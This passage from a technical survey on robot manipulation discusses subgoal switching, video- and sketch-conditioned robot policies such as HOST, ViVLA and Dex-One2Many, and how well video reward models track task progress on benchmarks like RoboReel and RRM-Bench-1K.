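A switching rule can accept a picture too early or fail to accept it at all. If it accepts the picture of the cup under the tap before any water has run, the robot carries away an empty cup. If it never accepts a picture that the robot has reached, the robot keeps adjusting its position until the time limit. The limit prevents the robot from getting stuck forever, but it also means the robot can move on after failing a step, so if it runs out of time on the rinse, it will fill an unrinsed cup.

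In simulated maze tests, Pathak and colleagues scored the agent by how far it got along the list of landmarks without missing one, so reaching a later landmark earned no credit if the agent had skipped an earlier one. Such a score shows when a robot has missed a step, but not how it can recover.

A system that found its subgoals by search can recover by searching again from the current scene. The LEAP reimplementations do this during evaluation, whereas Nair and Finn's system searches only once, at the start, to save computation. Searching again is safe when the subgoals are only a means to the final picture, but when the list of subgoals is the person's instruction, a new search may leave out a step the person wanted, because the final picture doesn't show whether that step happened.

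Better switching wouldn't remove every failure. In Nair and Finn's maze, even subgoals placed by hand at the gaps in the walls didn't produce perfect results. They concluded that the video predictions and the pixel-based cost function also needed improvement.

Generated pictures may also show scenes that the robot can't reach. Chatterjee and colleagues give several examples from SGE-Goal. One picture shows a cloth as a translucent double image, with its old and new shapes overlaid. Another shows a nonexistent magenta block in the spot from which the robot has just taken a blue one. No action will make the camera view match either picture, so a strict switching rule would wait until the time limit. A lenient rule might accept a close match, but it might also accept a scene in which the robot had done nothing.

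Some pictures show a scene that the robot can reach but that is wrong for the task. When the instruction was to put a fork to the left of a pot, SGE-Goal marked a destination on top of the pot. A reachability check would pass this picture, and the robot could follow it exactly and still get the task wrong. Finding such errors requires comparing the picture with the instruction.

### Moving objects

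A subgoal image of a grasp shows the gripper around an object at a particular place. If the object is on a conveyor moving at 5 centimetres a second and the arm needs two seconds to get there, the gripper closes 10 centimetres behind it. For the grasp to succeed, the image would have to show where the object will be at contact, and the robot would have to arrive at that moment. A still image doesn't show the object's speed or when the scene should occur.

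Making new pictures as the object moves may not be enough. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict future camera frames along with the robot's actions and were trained only on stationary objects. They moved the target and measured how far the planned grasp moved with it, from 0 for no response to 1 for following it completely. One model's average fell from 0.885 at the start of an attempt to 0.063 after 48 actions. Park and colleagues think that the arm's position, which in training always went with a particular target location, increasingly determines what the model does next.

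Their remedy edits the model's current camera image rather than a goal image. The system runs the model forward to estimate when the gripper will close, then extrapolates the object's motion to that time. It edits the camera image to show the object at the predicted spot and the arm back in its starting pose. The model treats this image as the present scene and plans a grasp for a stationary object, as in its training. The system then joins the plan to the arm's actual motion.

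In a simulated task where two arms grasp a moving object, this method succeeded in 83 per cent of 300 trials. The same model succeeded in 27 per cent when given perfect images of the scene a fixed 16 steps ahead. The comparison favours predicting the moment of contact, but the two systems also planned and joined their movements differently. When Park and colleagues kept the predicted time and place of contact but used the arm's current pose in the edited image, success fell to 52 per cent, so timing explains only part of the gain.

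A physical robot using the method picked up a moving piggy bank and put it in a basin in 23 of 30 trials, while two alternatives never succeeded. In another task, the robot set down a small goalpost in time to block a rolling ball in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for a version that kept replanning from the latest camera image. The method relies on the object's motion staying predictable until contact.

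## Video demonstrations and motion sketches as instructions

A video of a person doing a task shows the timing and the movement between subgoals, which a sequence of subgoal images lacks. It can show how level a cup stayed, how fast it moved and how many times the person rinsed it. Some systems use the video to score the robot's attempts, and others give it to the policy as an instruction.

In 1994, Kuniyoshi and colleagues described robots that learn to handle objects by watching a person do a task once. Duan and colleagues (2017) treated one-shot imitation as a machine-learning problem and trained a network that stacked blocks after a single demonstration. Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to videos of people.

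### From frames to actions

An ordinary VLA chooses its actions from the current observation o_t and a written instruction ℓ. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as

A_t ~ π(A_t | o_t, ℓ),

where A_t is a chunk of actions, a short sequence that starts at step t. A video-conditioned policy has one more input:

A_t ~ π(A_t | o_t, ℓ, V),

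where V = (I₁, …, I_N) is the list of video frames. The video contains no robot actions, so the policy has to work out from the pictures what its own arm should do.

Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, built a policy of this kind from π0.5, the VLA that served as a baseline in several tests of robot memory. It works in five steps:

1. A program picks 32 frames from the video, either evenly spaced or concentrated around key moments such as the closing of a hand.
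2. An image encoder divides each frame into a 4 × 4 grid and describes each of the 16 cells with a token, a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small network adds the cell's position and the frame's number to each token.
4. The 512 video tokens join the tokens for the robot's camera views and the written instruction in a single sequence, [Z_video; Z_observation; Z_instruction]. In the attention layers, each of these tokens becomes a weighted mix of all of them, with more weight on related ones. A token for the drawer handle in front of the robot can therefore draw on video tokens that show a hand on a handle.
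5. A second network starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of arm commands.

During training, the policy receives a video of a person doing a task and learns to reproduce the actions from a robot's recording of the same task. The encoding is fairly coarse, so a quick tap or a slight tilt could easily get lost. The videos last 11.6 seconds on average, which puts evenly spaced frames a little under 0.4 seconds apart, and each token summarises a block 56 pixels wide.

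### Essential and incidental features

Suppose a person films herself fetching water to instruct a robot. She rinses the cup twice, fills it, carries it slowly around a chair with her left hand and sets it on a mat. The video shows all of this, but not which parts the robot has to copy. She may have rinsed twice because the cup was dirty, and walked slowly because the cup was full or because she was tired.

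The person has in mind a set A of acceptable trajectories, and the video shows one of them, τ*. Many sets contain τ*. The smallest contains only τ*, so the robot would have to copy every pause. A much larger one contains every trajectory that ends with the cup on the mat, which is the same set a goal image would specify. The rules "rinse twice", "rinse at least once" and "rinse until clean" all fit the same recording.

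More demonstrations help, because a feature that varies among good demonstrations can't be essential. If people choose the left or right hand at random, the probability that n independent demonstrations all use the same hand is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6 per cent for five demonstrations. A single video can't show this variation, so something else has to determine whether the hand matters, such as a written instruction, the designer's choice of representation or the examples used in training.

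*Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in how much of the video a system preserves. A system that preserves too much can only replay the recorded motion, and one that preserves too little leaves the task underspecified.

### Keeping the relations and discarding the motion

Dex-One2Many preserves the relations between the hand and the objects, and the order in which they occur. A VLM describes the video with a fixed vocabulary of predicates, including "grasp", "contact" and "inside". Others, such as "pre-grasp", mean that a relation is about to begin. The system starts a new stage whenever the set of relations changes. In a task where the robot sweeps a toy cat into a dustpan, one stage begins when the hand grasps the tool, and the last relation to appear is the toy being inside the dustpan. The resulting description resembles a formula and leaves out the positions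 of the objects, the path of the hand and the exact grasp.

The robot then learns the task by reinforcement learning in simulation. For each stage, a program generates many starting scenes that satisfy the required relations, with different object positions and grasps. The reward rises as the next relation comes closer to being true. Starting from intermediate stages lets the robot practise the end of a task before it has mastered the beginning. Success on the sweeping task was over 90 per cent with these starts and about 16 per cent without them. The video is used only to define the training problem and is not an input to the finished policy.

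Lee and colleagues compared Dex-One2Many with two methods that stay closer to the recorded motion. One converts the person's hand movements into robot movements, and the other rewards the robot for moving the object as the person did. On a real arm with a multi-fingered hand, Dex-One2Many led by only 6.5 percentage points when the objects and goals were in the same places as in the video. In new arrangements, it succeeded in 60 to 85 per cent of the 20 trials on each task, while neither alternative exceeded 15 per cent. In simulation, robots with different hands also learned different grasps from the same description.

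This choice suits tasks where the person cares about the relations, but not stirring, because one turn and ten turns produce the same relations if the spoon stays in the hand and inside the bowl. Carrying a cup level poses a similar problem, because "grasp" and "inside" don't describe tilt. Adding "upright" to the vocabulary would record the tilt, but the VLM would then have to judge whether the person kept the cup upright on purpose.

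### Aligning the robot with the video

A system can also keep the whole video and work out which part applies now. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HOST* that earlier policies struggled because people and robots move at different speeds. Ten seconds into the task, the person in the video may have put the cup down while the robot is still reaching for it.

HOST therefore places both recordings on a shared scale of task progress. To prepare the training data, an alignment network compares every video frame i with every robot frame j and computes a cost c(i, j), which is low when the two seem to show the same stage. Dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning sequences, then finds the cheapest match between the recordings:

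R(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{R(i−1, j−1), R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1)},

where R(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching everything up to frames i and j. HOST uses a smooth version of the minimum so that the network can learn from the result. Each step moves forward in one recording or both and never backwards, so the match preserves the order of events.

The match also determines what the policy learns to predict. Let f(t) be the video frame that matches robot step t, and let g convert video frames back to robot steps. The training target at step t consists of the robot steps

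g(f(t) + i), for i = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

Suppose a person reaches for a cup in 10 frames and the robot takes 30. At robot step 15, the matching video frame is 5. With H = 4, the next stretch of video is frames 5 to 8, so the target is the matching robot steps, 15, 18, 21 and 24. An ordinary policy would predict steps 15 to 18 whatever the video showed.

When the robot attempts a new task, the model receives a short window of the video. It estimates how far the robot has progressed within that window, predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next, and derives actions from those predicted images. The window then moves to match the estimated progress.

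Chen and colleagues tested HOST on a real two-armed robot, using tasks that required skills absent from its training data. It succeeded in 62 per cent of trials on average, 43 percentage points more than the best alternative given the same video. The table shows how much of this came from the alignment.

| Version of HOST | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Receives the whole video | 21% |
| Receives a window chosen by clock time | 29% |
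| Receives a window chosen by task progress | 45% |
| Also predicts targets matched to the video | 62% |

Predicting images before actions also mattered. A version that had the matched targets but predicted actions directly from the video succeeded in 34 per cent of trials.

HOST treats the order of events in the video as essential. If the person happened to close the drawer before moving the cup, the robot should do the same. The position of the window also records progress, much like a place in a list of subgoal images. But if two identical button presses fall within one window, the estimate could jump from one to the other.

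Pace is harder to assess. A faster demonstration covers more of the task in the same number of frames, so its targets lie further ahead in the robot's recording. But people judged the trials by whether the robot completed the task, so the success rates don't show whether a faster video made the robot move faster.

CapPro, the system by Chen, Wu and colleagues, uses the video to guide each phase of a task rather than as a path to copy. During training, it learns to describe the current phase in words, such as "Move and rotate the fan". It samples a fixed number of frames and labels each with its relative position in the video, from 0 to 1. Ten-second and twenty-second recordings of the same motion therefore give the policy the same input, so this design ignores the speed of the demonstration.

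### Predicting the demonstrator's actions

*See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViVLA before HOST. ViVLA has to predict the actions in the demonstration video as well as the robot's own next actions, so it has to learn from the demonstrator's movements. A model that only has to recognise the objects in a video can learn a lot without tracking how the hand moves.

A video of a person has no action labels, so the system creates them. An encoder receives two frames a fixed interval apart and summarises the change between them as a latent action, a short code built from a vocabulary of 16 symbols. A decoder has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. This training alone tends to produce separate codes for human hands and robot arms. The decoder therefore also applies a code from one recording to a frame from another, which may show a different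 body, and generates the resulting frame. The encoder has to recover the original code from the starting frame and the generated one. The same code then comes to mean a similar movement for both bodies.

The policy learned from 892,911 pairs of demonstrations and robot recordings. During training, the program hid up to half of the video frames and up to half of the tokens in the remaining frames, so the model had to infer the missing parts of the action.

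On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained on eight tasks from each of four groups and held back the other two in each group. ViVLA succeeded in 65 per cent of trials on the held-back tasks, compared with 35 per cent for AWDA, an earlier system that also receives a video, and 13 per cent for the best VLA without a video. When the video showed a different model of robot arm, ViVLA averaged 63 per cent, or about 46 per cent without predicted latent actions. On a real arm with videos of people, ViVLA succeeded in 74 per cent of trials on six new tasks, compared with 36 per cent for AWDA.

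Predicting the demonstrator's movements doesn't necessarily teach the robot to copy them. About nine tenths of the training pairs came from public datasets, where the program paired recordings that had nearly identical written instructions. Two recordings of "put the cup on the plate" may follow different paths at different speeds, so these pairs teach the policy to do the same task but not to copy the movements. In the remaining tenth, the program derived the robot's motion from the person's hand and object movements, so the paths match. The choice of training pairs therefore influences which features of a demonstration the policy treats as essential, even without an explicit rule.

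### A benchmark with the same prompt for every task

RoboReel, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, compares several of these approaches on the same ten tabletop tasks. Six people recorded its 3,000 demonstrations, and a simulator reproduces the scenes. The video-conditioned versions of π0.5 always receive the written prompt "complete the task", so only the video is meant to specify the task.

RoboReel has four test suites. The first has no irrelevant objects in training or testing. The second includes them in both. The third adds them only at test time, to both the human video and the robot's scene. The fourth gives the policy measured positions of points on the hand and objects.

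The table shows success rates for policies trained on uncluttered scenes. In the third column, a VLM converts the video into a written instruction, and π0.5 receives only that instruction. The last column shows results for the key-frame version with clutter added at test time.

| Task | Evenly spaced frames | Key frames | Written instruction from the video | Key frames, new clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
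| Close drawer | 98% | 100% | 88% | 70% |
| Push cube | 78% | 100% | 18% | 32% |
| Press toaster lever | 83% | 88% | 32% | 27% |
| Open lid | 93% | 73% | 20% | 63% |
| Put bowl on plate | 32% | 47% | 2% | 25% |
| Pick up cube | 55% | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| Empty basket | 18% | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Put toys in basket | 20% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| Put toy in drawer and close it | 17% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Stack three cups | 12% | 8% | 0% | 12% |

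Key frames and evenly spaced frames performed about equally well in uncluttered scenes, averaging around 50 per cent. With new clutter, key frames did better on seven of the ten tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that evenly spaced frames include more uninformative moments, which act as noise when the scene changes.

The video-conditioned policies also did better than the one given a written instruction, but the type of instruction wasn't the only difference between them. The written-instruction policy trained for 30,000 steps instead of 50,000, and Gu and colleagues kept its vision-language network fixed. A poor description of the video could also account for some of the gap.

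Every approach did badly on tasks with several steps, where a single failed grasp can ruin the attempt. SeeDo, which turns the video into a plan for ready-made pick-and-place programs, was given the true location of every object. It put the bowl on the plate in 71 per cent of trials but emptied the basket in only 8 per cent and never stacked the cups. Of two earlier video-conditioned systems, Vid2Robot never exceeded 30 per cent on any task in the first three suites, and UniSkill exceeded 30 per cent only on the drawer task.

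PointPolicy, the system in the fourth suite, learns from points tracked in human videos, without robot demonstrations. It roughly followed the person's motion towards the toys, cups or toaster. It closed the drawer and pushed the cube well but often failed to grasp objects, and it scored zero on the toaster task and the four multi-step tasks. Its movements were accurate only to about two or three centimetres, which is enough to push an object but too imprecise to grasp a narrow handle.

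To check the simulator, Gu and colleagues ran two systems on three real tasks. The simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.92, although six points are too few for a precise estimate.

RoboReel doesn't measure whether a robot copied the process. Closing the drawer counts as a success if the drawer moves at least halfway in, and pushing the cube counts if it moves five centimetres in any direction. The robot may put the toys in the basket in either order. Gu and colleagues included only tasks with goals of this kind, which they list as a significant limitation. In principle, a set of final pictures could convey nearly all of these tasks. A high score therefore shows that a policy recognised and completed the task, but not that it used the extra information in the video.

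### What a camera shows of manner

A clear video shows much of how a task is done, including the hand's path and speed, the angle of a tool, and the moment the tool touches an object. It usually can't show how hard the hand presses or squeezes. For example, scrubbing a pan and wiping it lightly can involve almost the same movements. The fingers may also hide where they touch an object, and an opaque cup hides how much water the person has to balance.

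The HOST paper (Chen et al.) acknowledges that video doesn't convey contact forces and suggests recording them with tactile gloves. Force sensors have already helped robots count button presses, but ordinary videos of people don't include force measurements.

A system trained on such videos must get the missing forces from another source. In Dex-One2Many, the video shows that the person held the tool, but how firmly to hold it comes from simulation. A program generates grasps for the robot's hand and tests them in simulation against outside forces. Each grasp comes with a command that keeps the fingers pressed against the object. When Lee and colleagues left out this command at the start of practice attempts, success on the sweeping task fell from over 90 per cent to about 48 per cent, and the robot often dropped the tool.

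Even visible features of a demonstration affect the robot's behavior only if the encoding keeps them and training teaches the policy to use them. The π0.5 policies in RoboReel receive each frame's number, so they could in principle distinguish a slow demonstration from a fast one. But they learned from robot recordings produced by a motion planner. If a person lifted the bowl in a high, slow arc, the robot in the recording didn't have to, so training did little to teach the policies to copy how the person moved.

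A direct test would use pairs of videos that have the same first and last scenes but differ in path or speed, and measure whether the robot's movements differ in the same way. RoboMME, one of the memory benchmarks, includes tasks that a robot learns from a video, but those videos don't show real people.

### Drawing the motion instead

A person can also draw the path. *RT-Trajectory* (2023) introduced a policy that receives a rough sketch of the gripper's path, laid over the camera image. Marks on the line show where the gripper should close and open, and one version used colour to represent time and height. A program could compute the training sketches afterwards from the recorded positions of the robot's arm, so nobody had to draw them. This resembles relabelling failed attempts with the goals they happened to reach.

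With the same training data, the sketch-conditioned policy could handle a wider range of new tasks than policies given text or goal images. A picture of a folded towel shows the result but not which corner to lift or which way to pull. The instruction "fold the towel" leaves out the same details, and a line drawn from one corner to the other supplies them.

A sketch also partly shows what matters to the person, because they chose to draw the path, whereas a video records the path whether or not they care about it. The sketch still doesn't show how closely the robot must follow the line. It also leaves depth ambiguous, because many paths through the room look the same from one camera. Circles drawn on top of each other don't clearly show how many times to stir.

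Later research has replaced the single line with the tracks of many points, which a program can extract from human videos. PointPolicy is one such method. Its results in RoboReel show that a path can guide the gripper to a bowl without specifying how to grasp the rim, a limit that sketches probably share.

### Bodies, viewpoints and performers

A video of a person shows hands, elbows and a viewpoint that the robot lacks. ViVLA performed almost as well when its videos showed a different robot arm, but only after training on paired recordings of both arms. HOST needed 193,462 robot recordings to learn to follow a demonstration before it could adapt to demonstrations by people, using 5,847 human videos. A version trained only on the human videos and their matching robot recordings performed poorly.

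Differences between the filmed scene and the robot's scene also reduce success. When Chen and colleagues changed the number and layout of objects, ViVLA's success on five real tasks fell from 80 to 70 per cent. Changing the camera angle or background reduced success more than changing the lighting. HOST lost only 1 point under different lighting, 6 in a different scene and 9 when a person moved an object during the attempt.

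Someone also has to perform the task, which takes longer than typing a sentence but much less time than training a robot in the usual way. Recording a video for HOST took about 29 seconds per task, while collecting 50 robot demonstrations and retraining a policy on them took at least four hours. The best retrained policy succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for HOST. Retraining also made the policies worse at familiar tasks, and even the least affected policy kept only 43 per cent of its earlier performance on them.

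People can do a task differently when they demonstrate it for a robot. Gu and colleagues asked their demonstrators to work at a controlled speed and keep their hands visible. A policy that copied the speed of these videos would learn the pace set by the recording instructions rather than the pace at which people normally do the task.

### When the policy can ignore the video

A policy does not need the video if its other inputs already reveal the task. The fixed prompt keeps the text from revealing it, but the scene still can. For example, if the scene contains only a toaster, a policy trained on RoboReel could infer that it should press the lever.

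The two cube tasks offer a rough check on whether the policies used the video. If the tasks' scenes look alike, a policy that ignored the video would behave the same way in both. Its two success rates could then add up to at most 100 per cent, provided that no attempt could count as both a push and a lift. In uncluttered scenes, the rates added up to 133 per cent with evenly spaced frames and 123 per cent with key frames, which suggests that the video had an effect. The evidence is weak, because an attempt in which the robot lifts the cube and carries it sideways can count as both. For policies trained and tested with clutter, the sums were only 85 and 70 per cent, so the check can't rule out that they ignored the video.

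Chen and colleagues tested ViVLA with either the video or the written instruction removed from the input. The table shows success rates for two tasks from the training set and three new ones, with videos of people as demonstrations.

| Input | Close basket (trained) | Stir in tray (trained) | Stack block (new) | Beat drum (new) | Push toy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and instruction | 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
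| Video only | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Instruction only | 90% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

ViVLA clearly relied on the video for new tasks, but it did almost as well without a video on familiar ones, partly because training sometimes left out the video so that the policy could work from instructions alone. Being able to work without a video is useful if the robot only has to finish the task. But if a person films a familiar task to show an unusual way of doing it, such as stirring slowly in the opposite direction, the policy can still stir in its usual way and be counted as successful.

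## Judging the whole video instead of the last frame

A robot that ignores a demonstration can still count as successful if the test checks only the result. To reward it for following a process, the designer needs a score that depends on the whole attempt. Video reward models aim to provide one. They take a video of the attempt and a description of the task, which may be a sentence or a recording of someone doing it, and compute

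S(τ) = F(o₀, o₁, …, o_T; g).

Two attempts with the same last frame can now get different scores because F also receives the earlier frames. But F can still ignore those frames, discard their order or misinterpret them.

### Similarity, verdicts and progress curves

Some models score an attempt by its similarity to the description. VLM-RM (2023) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into lists of numbers. An image and a sentence that describes it get similar lists, so the reward is the similarity between the lists for the camera image and the task description. This worked without further training of CLIP for tasks such as doing the splits, a pose that a single image can show.

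RoboCLIP (2023) compares a video of the robot's attempt with a video of a demonstration. A video network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the reward is the scalar product of the two lists. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, reimplemented RoboCLIP and found that the rewards for different successful videos of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude. The raw reward therefore has no obvious threshold for success, and they had to rescale it for each task.

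Other systems give a VLM the instruction and frames from the attempt, and have it judge whether the robot completed the task. RoboReward (2026) grades the attempt from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes or no.

A progress curve estimates how complete the task is at every moment of the attempt. GVL has a VLM make this estimate for each frame, and shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't just give later ones higher values. TOPReward (2026) measures progress by the probability that a VLM assigns to the word affirming that the task is complete. ProcVLM first lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress from the list.

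Unlike a single verdict, a progress curve can fall when the robot drops something. If the reward at each step is the change in progress, the robot gets positive reward for advancing and negative reward for undoing its work. As in VIP, the undiscounted sum of these rewards is the last progress value minus the first, but here the last value can depend on the whole video.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what they estimate. Some estimate the time left, and others estimate which of two attempts is better. The choice of what to estimate matters after a setback. If a robot drops a cup it can easily pick up again, the task is less complete than before, but the chance of eventual success may hardly change.

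### Averaging the frames loses their order

CLIP accepts only still images. To apply it to a video, Wybitul and colleagues computed a list φ(o) for each of N frames and took the average:

v = (1/N)·[φ(o₁) + φ(o₂) + … + φ(o_N)].

The score is the similarity between v and the list for the sentence. As with a sum over single frames, rearranging the frames doesn't change the score. For example, a film of a door opening shows a door closing when played backwards, but both versions have the same average. The sentences "the door opens" and "the door closes" may get different lists, but whichever scores higher for one version also scores higher for the other, so the model is wrong about one of the versions.

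Averaging also discards durations and counts. If every frame appears twice, the average stays the same, so v reflects only the share of time each scene takes up. A sum over single frames at least keeps the total time.

A network that processes the frames together can avoid this problem, but it may not learn to use their order.

### Early results on the order of actions

Wybitul and colleagues built ViSTa in 2024 to find out whether VLMs could supervise tasks with several steps. It has over 4,000 videos, more than 3,000 of them from a simulated home, more than 900 from the real world and 53 from the game Minecraft. Each video shows one to eight actions. In each test, a model receives a video and several descriptions and must choose the description that matches.

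They tested three models, all now old. CLIP received the average of 32 frames. ViCLIP, a smaller model that accepts video directly, received eight frames. GPT-4o received 16 frames, described them, wrote a summary and then scored how well the summary fitted each description.

In ViSTa's permutation problems, all the videos contain the same actions in different orders. GPT-4o's score began to fall once the videos had more than four actions, and at eight it was about half its original value. CLIP and ViCLIP did barely better than always choosing the most common answer. This was inevitable for CLIP, since it had no information about order.

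In the general sequence problems, the descriptions could also differ in their actions and objects. CLIP's score did not fall as the number of actions rose from two to eight. The number of frames and the size of the model mattered most in these problems. If only one description mentions a banana and a drawer, a model can find the right answer by recognising those objects. A high score on a test of long tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a sequence, unless the wrong answers contain the same objects and actions as the right one.

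GPT-4o's decline on long permutations may have come partly from the sampling, because 16 frames for eight actions leave only two per action. In other ways the test was easier than supervising a robot. The models chose from a short list of descriptions, whereas a robot in training may do something that fits none of them.

### Bad manner in successful attempts

A robot can complete every step in the right order and still behave unacceptably, for example by knocking a cup against the tap while delivering it. *"Task Success" is not Enough* (2024), by Guan and colleagues, proposed using VLMs to check entire trajectories for such behaviour. Wybitul and colleagues describe the results as promising but note surprising failures in models that seemed capable. In more recent work on a real robot, cited by Liang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that learned reward models gave too much reward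 to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

These models rarely receive the whole video. The basic VLM judge that Gumbsch and colleagues used receives five frames, and Robometer, another recent reward model, receives eight. If a robot carries a cup for a minute, eight evenly spaced frames are more than eight seconds apart, so the model can miss it if the cup tips briefly, just as a sequence of subgoal images can. More frames help, but they make the model slower and more expensive to run.

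### Crediting only what still holds

Liang and colleagues also built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, and tested 27 current evaluators on it, including general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It has 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that the policies actually made, not staged ones. Four suites of videos separate success from things that usually go with it:

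- Action–Effect contains motion without a result, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint contains attempts in which the robot uses the wrong object or destination, leaves out an item, or does a step before its prerequisite. Every grasp and release may go smoothly.
- Persistence/Reversal contrasts conditions that last with conditions that the robot achieves and later loses.
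- Visibility shows an attempt through a camera that misses the decisive evidence, usually paired with a view that includes it.

The correct progress curve comes from a task-state label. For each task, Liang and colleagues listed the units that earn credit and the rule for whether each unit keeps it. An object that must stay in place loses its credit if the robot moves it away, while a required action keeps its credit once done. Annotators then marked the time of each completion, failed attempt and loss in the videos, and a program applied the rules to these events to produce a score for every moment. The rules serve a similar purpose to explicit temporal-logic formulas, which can also judge an attempt.

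In one video, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. It completes two of the four units, but after 19.6 seconds it sweeps the shelf off the table, and the label falls to zero. A second record, which adds up completed actions, ends at 0.25. The two records ended at different values in more than a third of all attempts.

Most units describe the present scene, so the label depends on history only for required actions and prerequisites. For example, a photograph taken after the shelf fell would show that the books weren't on it. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a score follows the current state of the task, which is easier than judging a process. The persistence suite comes close to testing the "stay" reading of a goal.

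### How well the scores follow the task

The main test samples one frame per second and checks whether the score moves in the same direction as the label. The label changes at 17,381 steps in the test, but falls at only 1,702 of them, about 10 per cent.

Because falls are rare, a model that always predicts a rise is right 90 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore use Macro-F1, which gives rises and falls equal weight. For each direction, precision is the share of the model's predictions that are right, recall is the share of real changes that it finds, and

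F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A model that always predicts a rise would have a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 1 for rises, giving an F1 of 0.949. Its F1 for falls would be 0, so the average of the two would be 0.474. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best single-camera score, 0.632, and half of the 18 specialised reward models scored below 0.474.

The table shows some of the results. The last column covers 34 failed attempts from the first two suites. It gives the share whose final score was at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task.

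| Evaluator | Real falls found | Predicted falls that were real | Macro-F1 | Failures scored like successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% | 0.632 | No final score |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24% | 74% | 0.553 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 24% | 70% | 0.624 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.596 | 50% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.554 | 9% |
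| TOPReward | 50% | 11% | 0.437 | 56% |
| Always predicts a rise | 0% | None predicted | 0.474 | No final score |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest Macro-F1 but found only about a third of the falls, and two thirds of the falls it predicted weren't real. When given the whole sequence, it was right much more often when it predicted a fall, but it found fewer of the real ones. Context seems to smooth out small changes, whether or not they are real. TOPReward found half the falls mainly because it predicted falls so often, including at 44 per cent of the steps where the task was advancing.

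How well general-purpose VLMs detected falls depended heavily on the cause. After a dropped object or a failed release, they found falls clearly more often than chance, given their overall rate of predicting falls. After a placement at the wrong destination, they did hardly better than chance, and they found at most 6 per cent of these falls when they received the whole sequence. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion. Unlike a dropped object, a wrong placement looks like progress to a model that doesn't check the destination against the instruction.

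On the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, 19 of 26 evaluators had a lower Macro-F1 than a baseline that always predicts a rise. This suite comes closest to testing whether steps are done in order, but it also covers wrong objects, wrong destinations and missing items, and Liang and colleagues report no separate result for order. None of the four suites tests exact counts or manner, such as speed or gentleness.

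Evaluators responded better when the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer found 55 per cent of these falls in progress, and one version of Robo-Dopamine, a model that compares pairs of scenes, found 68 per cent. RoboReward found none and VLAC-Cut found 15 per cent, although VLAC-Cut was the best of the specialised models at finding falls in general. There were only 66 falls of this kind and 54 after wrong placements, so small differences between models mean little.

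### Good rankings from unreliable curves

The final scores were much more useful. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all attempts, every attempt selected using Robometer was fully complete, compared with 93 per cent for RoboReward and 47 per cent for a random selection.

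RoboReward did this while detecting only 4 per cent of the falls. It left its grade unchanged at nearly three quarters of the steps, partly because a five-grade scale is too coarse to show most changes. This does little harm when ranking finished attempts, because a good ranking only requires that better endings get higher grades.

Value-order correlation, a common test of progress curves, hides this weakness. It measures how closely scores rise with time in successful attempts. Liang and colleagues included a control that bases its scores only on elapsed time, without using the video. It has a perfect correlation of 1.000 but never detects a fall. RoboReward's correlation was 0.807, one of the highest among the specialised models. In attempts that went backwards or ended incomplete, scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

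Training data probably contributes to this. Reward models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, and a common label for a frame is its position in the video, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This works as long as the robot keeps advancing, but the label never falls. Some developers add reversed videos as examples of lost progress, but a real accident can look different. For example, a falling cup doesn't look like a reversed video of a cup being put down.

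The scores also depend on the camera. Hiding the decisive evidence lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 single-view evaluators. When the view showed none of the task, six of the seven VLMs, comparing two frames at a time, still reported progress at 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. They had no way to report that the evidence was insufficient. Adding cameras helped models with a separate input for each view. On attempts filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727 when it received all three views.

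### When the earlier frames help

A reward model may need more than the last frame, even if its final score depends mostly on how the attempt ends. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe a system, later called WorldGym, that generates videos of what a robot would do and asks GPT-4o whether the attempt succeeded. In an early version, GPT-4o received only the first and last frames. On videos from a standard simulator, its accuracy ranged from 59 to 83 per cent across four groups of tasks. They report that accuracy was significantly higher with the entire video.

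The size of the gain is uncertain because there are no reported whole-video figures for the same four groups. For one group, in which the robot handles various objects, accuracy with two frames was 71 per cent. With the whole video, GPT-4o recognised 95 per cent of the successful attempts in that group and mistook very few failures for successes.

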